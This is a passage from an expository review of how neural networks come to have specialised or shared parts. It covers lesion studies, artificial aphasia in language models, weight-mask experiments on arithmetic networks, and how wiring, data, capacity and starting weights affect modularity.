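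A computer chip can serve as a test case because engineers already know how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a processor from the era of early video games. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game.

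A neuroscientist might call these last ones "Donkey Kong transistors", although the chip's designers assigned no transistors to particular games. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that Jonas and Kording considered the causal link highly superficial. A transistor may serve an elementary operation that only one of the three games needs to start. Testing more programs would probably expose the mistake, but a random baseline wouldn't, because the damage is real and repeatable.

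### Specialised parts whose removal does little

Conversely, a part can have a special role even if removing it does little harm. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer from a language model and found that a later layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons and so might be expected to encourage such compensation.

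Plaut and Shallice had seen partial compensation in another reading network, whose connections ran in both directions. When they damaged the connections that cleaned up pronunciations, signals from the meaning neurons did part of the cleanup. Both networks compensated immediately, without further training. If training continues after the damage, compensation can be complete. Bullinaria and Chater found that networks with spare capacity always relearned their tasks fully, which erased any dissociation.

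A researcher can check for compensation by holding later components at their original activations during the ablation, so that they can't adjust to it. Removing several candidate parts together also tests for compensation, and it detects backups that were active all along. Without these checks, small values on the diagonal of a damage matrix are weak evidence against specialised parts.

### Language models with artificial aphasia

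Three studies from 2026 damage language models and compare the results with aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The best-known contrast is between Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in short, effortful phrases but understand relatively well, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which they speak fluently with little content and understand poorly.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion weights each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the values in one weight matrix of one layer. Another language model then checked for symptoms of aphasia in the damaged models' answers and in 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia.

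Symptom rates differed greatly between humans and models. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' answers, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% and 43.4% respectively. In a subset that speech specialists had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical syndrome, and none of 255 model samples did. Damage to attention layers, which move information between words, produced a modestly different mix of symptoms from damage to feedforward layers, which process each word's information separately. Each kind of damage caused at least one symptom in just under 60% of answers.

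Larger models withstood more damage. In one with 7 billion weights, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Either compensation or work spread evenly across layers could explain this.

Roll and colleagues sampled lesions systematically, whereas *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for lesions that produced a chosen syndrome. The study removed attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from 11 models. Each model was asked to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts estimated how closely each answer matched the target syndrome. The search ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, removed them cumulatively until the classifier's probability passed 50%,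 and then restored every head that wasn't needed to keep it above 50%.

The search produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke-like answers in 17. It found both in 13 combinations, each of which looks like a double dissociation. But the paired lesions shared 517 heads in total, three times as many as expected by chance. Heads whose removal made answers more Broca-like also tended to be those whose removal made answers more Wernicke-like, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

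When the damaged models answered questions that the search had not used, their language was also worse in general, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended syndrome. The lesions therefore don't locate separate parts for grammar and meaning. A search through many combinations of heads can find the rare ones that push a particular answer in a particular direction.

The same study separated the two syndromes better by using directions in the model's activity. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, then added the difference to an undamaged model's activity as it wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended syndrome in 44 of 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia and 44 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. The wrong syndrome appeared in only 9 of the Broca's answers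 and 13 of the Wernicke's answers. These results show that a model can represent two styles of impaired speech differently, but not that a healthy answer depends on either direction, because the method adds activity instead of removing it.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added noise to the weights of LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, and compared its errors in naming 175 pictures with those of 88 patients. LLaVA has no stage that assembles speech sounds, so they predicted that its errors would resemble the patients' only where meaning was involved.

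The model and the patients tended to produce six of the eight response types on the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The exceptions were words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to it, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. This fits the prediction and supports the idea that people choose words and assemble sounds in separate stages. It isn't evidence of separate parts inside LLaVA, because the argument depends on the model lacking one of those stages.

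### What makes the inference stronger

Random interventions of equal size are a useful check on attempted repairs as well as on damage. In the Cinderella study, removing the matching syndrome's direction from the damaged models' activity eliminated the symptoms in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction eliminated them in 50 or 51. Both interventions turned most of the answers into gibberish, so the loss of symptoms doesn't show that the models were repaired. Researchers should also report the full spread of results from their random lesions.

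Tasks should also be equally difficult, but equal accuracy before the damage isn't enough to establish this. Malharin and colleagues lesioned their networks at a point in training when the networks did equally well on concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria's networks could get two sets of patterns 100% correct while being much closer to failing on one, because the outputs for that set lay nearer the threshold between right and wrong. Increasing the damage in small steps and comparing the two performance curves makes such differences visible.

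Held-out tasks test whether a part serves the function that its name implies. If a set of neurons handles grammar, removing it should impair grammatical tasks that weren't used to choose the neurons. Repeated training runs test whether the division is a stable result of training or an accident of one set of starting weights. Repeating the training is easy for small networks but takes a lot of compute for language models. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 random seeds, but the seeds varied the noise, not the training, so the consistent results apply to a single trained model.

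The "Donkey Kong transistors" would fail a sufficiency test because a handful of transistors cannot run a game on their own. In a recurrent network that performs two additions, the weights that Csordás and colleagues selected for one of them pass this test.

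## Do small networks separate different operations and reuse identical ones?

The double-addition network comes from a larger study by Csordás and colleagues (ICLR 2021), the first systematic attempt to find a network's modules by what they do instead of by how its neurons connect or respond. The study tests ordinary networks against two criteria. Specialisation requires different functions to use different weights, and reuse requires a function to use the same weights everywhere the network performs it.

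A network can separate different operations without reusing identical ones, for instance by keeping addition apart from multiplication while storing several copies of each. Reuse gives a component more training data and can also widen the range of inputs it handles. If a network uses a single multiplier for both a × b and (c + d) × e, the multiplier receives larger numbers in the second expression, because c + d can exceed the largest value of a. It therefore becomes able to compute a × b over a wider range.

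### Addition and multiplication

The first experiment tests specialisation in the network that either adds or multiplies. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, which favours sharing. Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 neurons and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. They then froze the weights and learned one weight mask for each operation.

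In both networks, the two masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and least in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the two operations could share at most 26% (1/3.8) of all the weights in use.

With only one operation's weights in place, accuracy stayed at 100% on that operation and fell to 3% or less on the other. When the feedforward network had only its addition weights, it tended to add the numbers even when instructed to multiply them. The LSTM tended to produce a number that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations are more intertwined.

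The inverted masks, which remove one operation's weights and keep the rest, give a less tidy picture.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | Those for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Those for multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Addition collapsed in both networks when the multiplication weights were removed, which would not happen if the operations were separable. Multiplication partly survived the removal of the addition weights, but only in the feedforward network. The networks therefore have some weights that serve one operation, but no separate module for each. Csordás and colleagues conclude that there is some bias towards specialisation, but that the separation may be too weak to prevent interference.

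### The same addition twice

The second experiment tests reuse in the networks that compute a + b and c + d. Each pair of numbers has its own input and output neurons, so the two sums can't share the outermost weights, but a single adder in the hidden layers could compute both. Both pairs come from the same range, so the adder would perform the same operation on the same range of inputs each time.

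A feedforward network can't run one adder on two pairs at once, because the activations would interfere. The researchers therefore gave it one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other. They tested the LSTM with all four numbers given at every step, so that it could do the sums in any order, and also with the pairs given one after the other.

The masks for the two sums overlapped little in every version. The full inverted-mask results show how independent the two sums are.

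| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for c + d | 99% | 3% |

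The LSTM learned addition twice, each time only from one pair's examples. Removing the weights in the mask for a + b left accuracy on c + d at 100%, so the remaining weights must contain a complete procedure for addition. Removing the weights for c + d gives the same result for a + b. If the network had a single adder, the mask for a + b would have to include it, and removing those weights would also ruin c + d.

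The separation might have come entirely from the input and output layers, where the weights for the two pairs have to differ. To check this, Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for a + b from the hidden layers only, and kept all the weights the full task needed in the input and output layers. The LSTM that received both pairs together still got 97% of the c + d sums right, but only 16% of the a + b sums. The feedforward network got 62% and 7% right, so its hidden layers separate the two sums less cleanly.

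In a further variant, however, the researchers left the outer layers intact and removed only one sum's hidden weights, and accuracy was around 90% on both sums. The networks apparently contain several subnetworks that can each add, and the experiment doesn't rule out that some of them serve both pairs.

### Shuffled digits, commands and photographs

Three further sets of experiments test whether the pattern extends beyond two-digit arithmetic. In the first, a feedforward network learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection under 11 different shufflings of the pixels, in sequence. After each task, the researchers froze the weights it used. They also reset the first layer each time so that it could, in principle, undo the new shuffle and let the network reuse its later layers. They expected the later layers to share all their weights, but found less than 20% sharing while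 the network still had free weights. Sharing rose only when a layer ran out of free weights or when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for the old weights. The network could therefore reuse old weights, but did not do so by default.

The second set concerns rules that apply to many inputs. In the SCAN dataset, a network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands. They then learned masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs also appeared in combinations. A network with a general rule for "twice" should use the same weights for "walk twice" and "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and the LSTM's mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for that action. The researchers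 infer that the networks had learned to recognise particular combinations.

That inference may go too far. The mask search favours the smallest set of weights that handles the restricted commands, so it could keep a shortcut for "jump" alone and discard the connection between "jump" and a general rule. The masked networks also did better than networks trained only on the restricted commands, so they kept some of what they had learned about combinations. Networks with masks learned on easy questions from the Mathematics Dataset, which covers tasks such as sorting and differentiation, also failed on many hard questions. The size of that drop in performance is hard to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy questions.

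The third set looks for specialisation in image classifiers, which researchers generally expect to share visual features across classes. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object. Masks trained without one class cut accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110, with little effect on the other classes. Without its aeroplane weights, the simple network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Training without dropout made the drops in accuracy roughly 30 to 40% smaller. Part of the effect may come from the search method, because "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer when no training image shows one, and removing weights that favour a wrong answer improves the search's results.

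### Sharing follows the wiring

In the two arithmetic experiments, different operations shared weights near their common inputs and outputs, while identical operations with separate inputs and outputs shared very few weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs connect than on how similar the operations are.

Their proposed reason is that routing data is hard for networks. To reuse the a + b adder for c + d, the network would have to bring c and d to it in the same format as a and b, then send the result to a different output. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data, so the weights that carry the numbers also transform them. Learning a second adder may be easier than learning weights that deliver both pairs in the same format.

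The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but don't test it directly. Their comparison also changes both the operations and the wiring. Testing a network that adds one pair and multiplies the other would help separate the two factors. If that network shared as little as the double-addition network, similarity between operations would make no difference once the wiring was fixed.

The wiring account also fits the results of Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026). In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, they trained networks on five arithmetic rules that shared inputs but had separate outputs. They found more sharing in the early layers and more specialisation in the late ones.

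Attention solves only part of the routing problem. A transformer can apply the same weights to several positions in parallel, so one multiplier could compute both products in a × b + c × d. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer, which normally has its own weights. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) proposes giving every layer the same weights, so that every operation is available at every step. It also adds a gate that can pass data through a layer unchanged, and reports good results on three tasks that test a network on longer problems than it trained on.

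### How much the method affects the result

Masks can give misleading results if the penalty on keeping weights is badly chosen. Too weak a penalty keeps weights that the task doesn't need, which may overstate sharing, while too strong a penalty removes essential ones. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask for the full task, raised the penalty until performance began to fall, then reduced it slightly. The amount of sharing was not very sensitive to the exact penalty, and the same setting worked for networks with layers of 800 and 2,000 neurons.

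Network size matters more. Networks that are too small to learn their task well tend to share more weights. In the addition and multiplication experiment, the percentage of shared weights kept changing with size even among networks much larger than the task required. This and the shuffled-digit results suggest that low sharing is partly due to spare capacity. The change with size also means that we can infer little about the tasks from a single overlap figure.

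The choice of subtask limits what a mask can reveal. The researchers always used part of the original training task, so the network had already learned the function they were looking for. But a single mask for addition can't show whether the network handles sums with and without carrying in different places. Testing that requires a separate mask for each kind of sum.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that masks can extract useful subnetworks even from random, untrained weights, so searching for a mask might create a function instead of finding one already in the network. Csordás and colleagues therefore applied their masks to only about half of a network's weights, in either the early or the late layers. If the masks had created a new procedure, the masked half should no longer work with the unmasked half. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. The exception was the largest feedforward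 network on double addition, perhaps because the masks cut some of its redundant routes in half.

They also checked that the method can detect sharing. They copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers received both pairs in the same form, and the masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. The low overlap in the original network is therefore not due to the method failing to detect sharing. In an image classifier, repeated searches for the same pair of classes produced masks that overlapped by 93% on average.

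In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) also tested masks on untrained networks, whose weights are random. The masks found subnetworks that performed a chosen function, but removing these subnetworks did not selectively impair that function. The inverted masks are therefore stronger evidence than the masks themselves, which makes the poor separation of addition from multiplication more significant.

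Masks may also be less informative when a solution is spread over most of the weights. Xu found that the transformer trained on addition and multiplication modulo 97 stopped working after he removed its smallest weights, and even after he rescaled all its weights by 5%. A learned mask might still succeed where this cruder pruning fails. Masks on individual weights can also miss divisions between subspaces. Saha and colleagues often found such divisions in networks without specialised neurons.

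### Later evidence of reuse

In one of the closest follow-ups, Lepori and colleagues applied the method to other tasks. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images, three of which showed one shape both inside and touching another. They then looked for separate weights for "inside" and "touching", and did the same for other pairs of visual and grammatical rules. In a small language model, removing the weights for one rule generally impaired that rule more than its partner. In the image network ResNet50, the removal results for three of the six rules did not differ significantly from those in untrained networks. The study supports some specialisation within a task, but it doesn't test whether a network reuses one rule in several places.

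In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) come closer to testing reuse. They trained a transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols and learned masks over its neurons' activations. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 20 to 30%, but the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting its symbols overlapped by 36 to 42%. All the operations use the same symbols, so the wiring alone doesn't readily explain why similar operations overlap more. The circuit for copying was largely contained in the others, and the circuit for repeating a string copied strings with 90% accuracy. These figures depend on the ablation method, because replacing activations with zeros instead of averages selected noticeably different neurons.

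How often a task uses a function may also affect whether a network learns a shared module for it. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) built tasks from simple functions and searched the pruned networks for modules matching those functions. It found them more often when more outputs depended on the same intermediate function. Double addition uses its adder in only two places, so a shared adder may offer little advantage.

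The strongest evidence of reuse comes from a much larger network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

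Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's feedforward neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other feedforward neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. With one exception, the neurons most involved in the questions about months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

This result shows that ordinary training can produce a reusable adder, so the failure in the double-addition network does not generalise to all networks. The result is still compatible with the wiring account, because Llama receives months and numbers through the same input layer, and attention brings both quantities to the same position before the model adds them. The double-addition network has no such shared position. Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and only questions that require addition, so it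 remains open whether Llama uses the same neurons to count backwards from July or to find the distance between two months.

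## What makes training produce specialised parts or shared ones?

Ordinary training produced both Llama's single adder and the duplicate adders of the double-addition network. Researchers have looked for the cause of this difference in the tasks, the data, the network's size and starting weights, and the training penalties. The oldest explanation is interference.

### Interference between weight updates

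A hidden neuron in a network with shared weights often serves several outputs. In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) explains that such a neuron is likely to receive conflicting corrections to its incoming weights. The network then performs worse than one with separate hidden neurons for each output.

The conflict can be written down exactly for small training steps. Let g(A) be the gradient of task A's loss, meaning the list of rates at which that loss rises as each weight increases, and let g(B) be the same for task B. A step on task A changes the weights by −η × g(A), where η is the step size. The loss on task B then changes as follows:

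change in B's loss ≈ −η × [g(A) · g(B)]

The dot multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the products. Suppose there are two weights, with g(A) = (0.4, 0.1) and g(B) = (−0.3, 0.2). The result is −0.12 + 0.02 = −0.10, so a training step on A with a step size of 0.1 raises B's loss by about 0.01, while lowering A's by about 0.017.

If tasks A and B use different weights, the product of their gradients is zero at every weight, so a training step on A neither harms nor helps B. Separate weights are therefore better only when the tasks would otherwise harm each other more than they help.

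Separate parts would be useful because they reduce interference between tasks, but that benefit doesn't by itself cause training to create them. Each training step lowers the current loss, whether or not a different arrangement would make later steps easier. According to Bullinaria, standard training of simple networks tends to spread the processing of all tasks over the whole hidden layer.

### Separate pathways for "what" and "where"

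In the primate brain, one pathway identifies objects and another locates them. *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn, 1989) tested whether this division helps a network learn. Each input was one of nine shapes at one of nine positions on a grid of 25 cells. Nine output neurons gave the shape and nine gave the position. In some networks every hidden neuron fed all the outputs, while in others one group fed only the shape outputs and the rest fed only the position outputs.

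The split networks developed more efficient internal representations than the unsplit networks only when both groups had enough neurons. Later researchers often took the study as evidence that evolution would favour separate pathways.

Bullinaria simulated that evolution. Each of 200 networks inherited the number of hidden neurons connected to each group of outputs, along with settings such as its learning rates. The weights started at random and changed only through training. Networks that learned well were more likely to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherited slightly altered settings.

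With 18 hidden neurons, the result depended on which loss training minimised. Under squared error, the population soon evolved an almost complete split, in which hardly any hidden neurons served both tasks. Under cross-entropy, it evolved no split, and the unsplit networks learned better than the split ones. With 36 hidden neurons, cross-entropy still led to unsplit networks, but the outcome under squared error varied with details as minor as the random seed.

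The form of the two losses may explain the difference. For a sigmoid output neuron with activation y and target t, squared error gives a correction proportional to (t − y) × y × (1 − y), while cross-entropy gives one proportional to t − y. If y is 0.01 and should be 0.9, the extra factor y × (1 − y) shrinks the correction to about 1% of its size. So when one task pushes the other's output to the wrong extreme, the output recovers slowly under squared error, which would make interference more harmful.

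Bullinaria later concluded in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that unsplit architectures are the most efficient in many simulations. So how much two tasks interfere depends partly on the learning method. Both studies also built the split into the architecture, so they are evidence about when separate parts help, not about whether training would produce them in an undivided network.

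### Changing goals and the cost of wiring

Evolutionary biologists have a similar puzzle, because organisms are full of modules but simulated evolution seldom produces any. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* attributes this to non-modular solutions being far more common than modular ones and usually performing better. Even a population that starts out modular loses its modules, because there is almost always an extra connection between modules that improves performance.

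In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that changing goals could counteract this tendency. Their networks took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The goal alternated between reporting whether both halves contained an object and reporting whether either half did. The two goals share their sub-tasks and differ only in how they combine the results. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the networks evolved a module for each sub-task, and after each change of goal evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules.

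The effect is fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. In *Selection Theorems*, Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues (2022) looked for general conditions under which learned systems become modular. They repeated the retina experiment with a simpler selection procedure and got non-modular networks whether or not the goal changed.

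The team suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks tuned to that switch. They proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with common sub-tasks and never using one twice, so that only a generally adaptable network would do well. They also proposed calling a change of goal modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that differ only in the weights of a single module. One reader objected that a large network may need only a tenth of its weights for any goal, so nearly every pair of goals would qualify. The team accepted the objection, which shows that a general condition is hard to define, even before testing it.

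Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules without changing the goal. They evolved networks to detect objects in both halves of the retina. In half of the trials, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured a low wiring cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. After 25,000 generations, the two groups differed greatly. The last two rows of the table show how long perfectly performing networks took to adapt when the goal changed.

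| Measure | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity of the wiring, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with separate neurons that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

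Clune and colleagues also mapped the best-performing network at every combination of total connection length and modularity. Networks with perfect scores existed at all levels of modularity, so selection for correct answers alone gave modular ones no advantage. But the perfect-scoring networks with the shortest total length were modular. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results.

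Penalising wiring also raised Q on a task with no separate halves, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The penalty therefore produces clusters even when there are no sub-tasks to assign to them. The left-right division in the main experiment is better evidence of specialised function, though the researchers inferred that function from the wiring and from what single neurons computed, without selectively damaging parts of the network to test it.

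These networks evolved through mutation and selection rather than gradient training. Brain-inspired modular training applies the same idea to gradient training. It gives each neuron a position in space, adds a penalty to the loss that grows with connection length, and swaps neurons where that shortens the wiring. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks and obtained better trade-offs than with an ordinary sparsity penalty or no penalty. Béna and Goodman point out that such studies needed another technique besides the wiring penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty alone would be enough under gradient training.

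### Scarce neurons and links

Béna and Goodman's two groups of neurons specialised strongly in their own digits only when hardly any links between the groups remained. The researchers measured specialisation in three ways, each of which scores how strongly group m is tied to digit k:

- the accuracy of a probe that reads digit k from group m alone
- the accuracy that a probe reading both groups loses on digit k when the researchers silence group m
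- the similarity of group m's activity across pairs of images that share digit k but differ in the other digit

They rescale each score so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Calling the result M(m, k), and numbering both groups and digits 0 and 1, the specialisation of the whole network is

F = | [M(0, 0) − M(0, 1)] − [M(1, 0) − M(1, 1)] | / 2

Suppose a probe on group 0 identifies digit 0 with 91% accuracy and digit 1 with 28%. Guessing gives 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2. If group 1 has the opposite pattern, F is |0.7 − (−0.7)| / 2 = 0.7.

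The three measures followed similar trends, which suggests that they capture something real. But even the second measures the failures of a newly trained probe, not those of the network's own output. All three therefore show where information about a digit is available, which is weaker evidence than a damage matrix would be.

Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the size of the network and its layout. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, and increased when the groups received letters from two different sets. It also increased when the groups had few neurons or when there were few links between the groups. Separate inputs and a narrow layer of five neurons before the output also encouraged it. When both groups received both digits, they specialised only once each group became too small to recognise both digits by itself.

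Giving the groups separate outputs, by contrast, reduced specialisation. The network took its answer from whichever group had the stronger output, and one group often ended up making all the decisions, which required it to know both digits. The researchers acknowledge that having one group decide while the other supplies context is also a kind of specialisation, but their measures don't detect it.

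Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single pair of images. In networks with many links, it collapsed as soon as the groups began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, both groups began to represent that digit. A single specialisation score for a trained network can hide these changes.

Scarce capacity also seems to encourage modularity in recurrent networks. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained networks on up to 20 tasks involving skills such as working memory and decision-making. With 64 or 32 neurons, the number of tasks made no clear difference to the modularity score Q. With 25 or 16 neurons, the networks had difficulty learning all the tasks, and Q rose with the number of tasks.

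*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a single task, on all tasks at once, and on tasks added one after another. Training on several tasks produced more modular wiring than training on one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Adding tasks gradually produced the most modular wiring, and those networks still performed well after the researchers pruned selected connections. Both studies measure how the weights cluster, but not what the clusters do.

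These findings seem to contradict those of Csordás and colleagues, whose networks shared more weights when they were too small for their task. Both findings can hold if limited capacity mainly removes duplication. A network without room for two adders has to share one, so it shares more weights. But when two groups are each too small to recognise both digits, they have to split the digits between them, which makes them more specialised.

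### Which values occur together

The data can also affect whether individual neurons specialise. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied networks that must represent several variables when activations can't be negative and training penalises large activations and weights. Earlier work had shown that each neuron in such a network represents a single variable if the variables are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. Roughly, the extreme values of the variables have to occur in all combinations, but it doesn't matter how often each one occurs.

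Take two variables, s₁ and s₂, each with an average of zero. A separate code uses one neuron for each:

z₁ = s₁ + b and z₂ = s₂ + b

The offset b keeps the activations from going below zero, and the cheapest code uses the smallest offset that does so. A mixed code uses the sum and the difference:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + c and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + c

Both variables can be recovered exactly from either code, and the squared weights have the same sum in both, so only the penalty on activations differs. This penalty is the average of z₁² + z₂².

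Suppose first that each variable is either −1 or 1, and that all four combinations are equally common. The separate code needs an offset of 1. Each neuron's mean squared activity is then 1 from the variation in its variable plus 1 from the squared offset, which makes 4 for the two neurons. In the mixed code, s₁ + s₂ can fall to −2, so the offset has to be 2/√2, whose square is 2. Each neuron's mean squared activity is then 1 + 2 = 3, which makes 6 for the two neurons, so the total is lower with the separate code.

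Now suppose only four other combinations occur: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variables still range from −1 to 1, but are never both at an extreme. The separate code still needs an offset of 1, so each neuron's mean squared activity is 0.5 + 1, which gives 3 for the two neurons together. In the mixed code, s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1, so the squared offset is only 0.5. Each neuron's mean squared activity is 0.5 + 0.5, which gives 2 for the pair, less than in the separate code.

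| Combinations in the data | Independent? | Cost of separate code | Cost of mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners, equally often | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| All four corners, with s₁ = s₂ in 60% of cases | No | 4 | 6 |
| Only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | No | 3 | 2 |

The middle row distinguishes range from independence, because its variables are correlated but all the corners still occur. Separate neurons remain more efficient there. In the last row, a mixed code is more efficient because the corners are missing, even though the variables are uncorrelated.

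The exact theorem covers networks that reproduce their inputs by purely linear steps, but Dorrell and colleagues found the same trend in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a new version of the what-and-where task, the network had to report which of nine regions contained a single lit pixel and where the pixel lay within that region. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, the hidden neurons separated the two variables, but only if training included the penalties and the ban on negative activations. Removing combinations at the corners made the neurons mix the variables, while removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlations between the variables had little effect as long as the corners remained.

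This may seem to conflict with Béna and Goodman's finding that correlated digits prevent specialisation, but part of the difference could come from measurement. If the two digits are equal half of the time, a probe on a group that recognises only one of them can predict the other correctly at least half of the time, so the group looks less specialised than it is. Dorrell and colleagues use a measure that corrects for this effect.

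The result concerns neurons that encode variables, and a task is usually more than a variable. It doesn't by itself support the claim that separable training text produces separable neurons in language models. A mixed code still keeps the two variables in separate subspaces.

### Starting weights

Two networks with the same layout, data and loss can still specialise to different degrees because their weights start at different values. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simplest case, a network with two hidden neurons, one output and no nonlinear function. Here "specialised" means that one neuron alone handles a feature of the data while the other stays inactive, so the analysis concerns redundancy between neurons rather than a division between tasks.

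Each hidden neuron forms a pathway from input to output, with a list of incoming weights w and one outgoing weight h. Jarvis and colleagues define the imbalance of a pathway as

λ = h² − |w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared incoming weights. With small training steps, λ never changes, because each step alters h² and |w|² by the same amount. It is therefore fixed by the starting weights, and it affects how fast the pathway learns. For suitably standardised inputs, the speed depends on

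k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relation between input and target. If s is 1, a balanced pathway has k = 2, while one with λ = 3 has k ≈ 3.6.

The two pathways in effect race to reduce the same error. As the faster one learns, it leaves less error for the other to learn from, which slows the other further. If the faster pathway finishes before the other has properly begun, the other learns nothing and the network is specialised. If the two start with similar imbalances, each learns part of the relation and they share the work.

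In earlier research, networks specialised when their neurons applied an S-shaped function to their input, but not when the function cut off negative values. Jarvis and colleagues reversed both results by choosing the starting weights. They also found that larger starting weights in a bigger network, trained to compress and reconstruct images, led to less separation between factors in the images. The quality of reconstruction stayed about the same, so we can learn little from performance alone about how a network divides its work.

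Specialisation in this sense also affects how much a network forgets when it learns a second task. In specialised networks, forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar. The usual explanation is that a moderately similar task reuses and overwrites neurons from the first task, whereas a very different task uses other neurons. Jarvis and colleagues found that in networks without specialised neurons, forgetting changed steadily with task similarity and did not fall when the tasks were very different.

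The starting weights also affect how well elastic weight consolidation works. This common remedy for forgetting penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task. Jarvis and colleagues found that it works better when the network specialises. This fits the gradients described above, because when the first task depends on only a few weights, the penalty can hold them still and leave the rest free to learn the second task. If the first task depends on all the weights, protecting it obstructs learning the second.

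### Sparsity penalties

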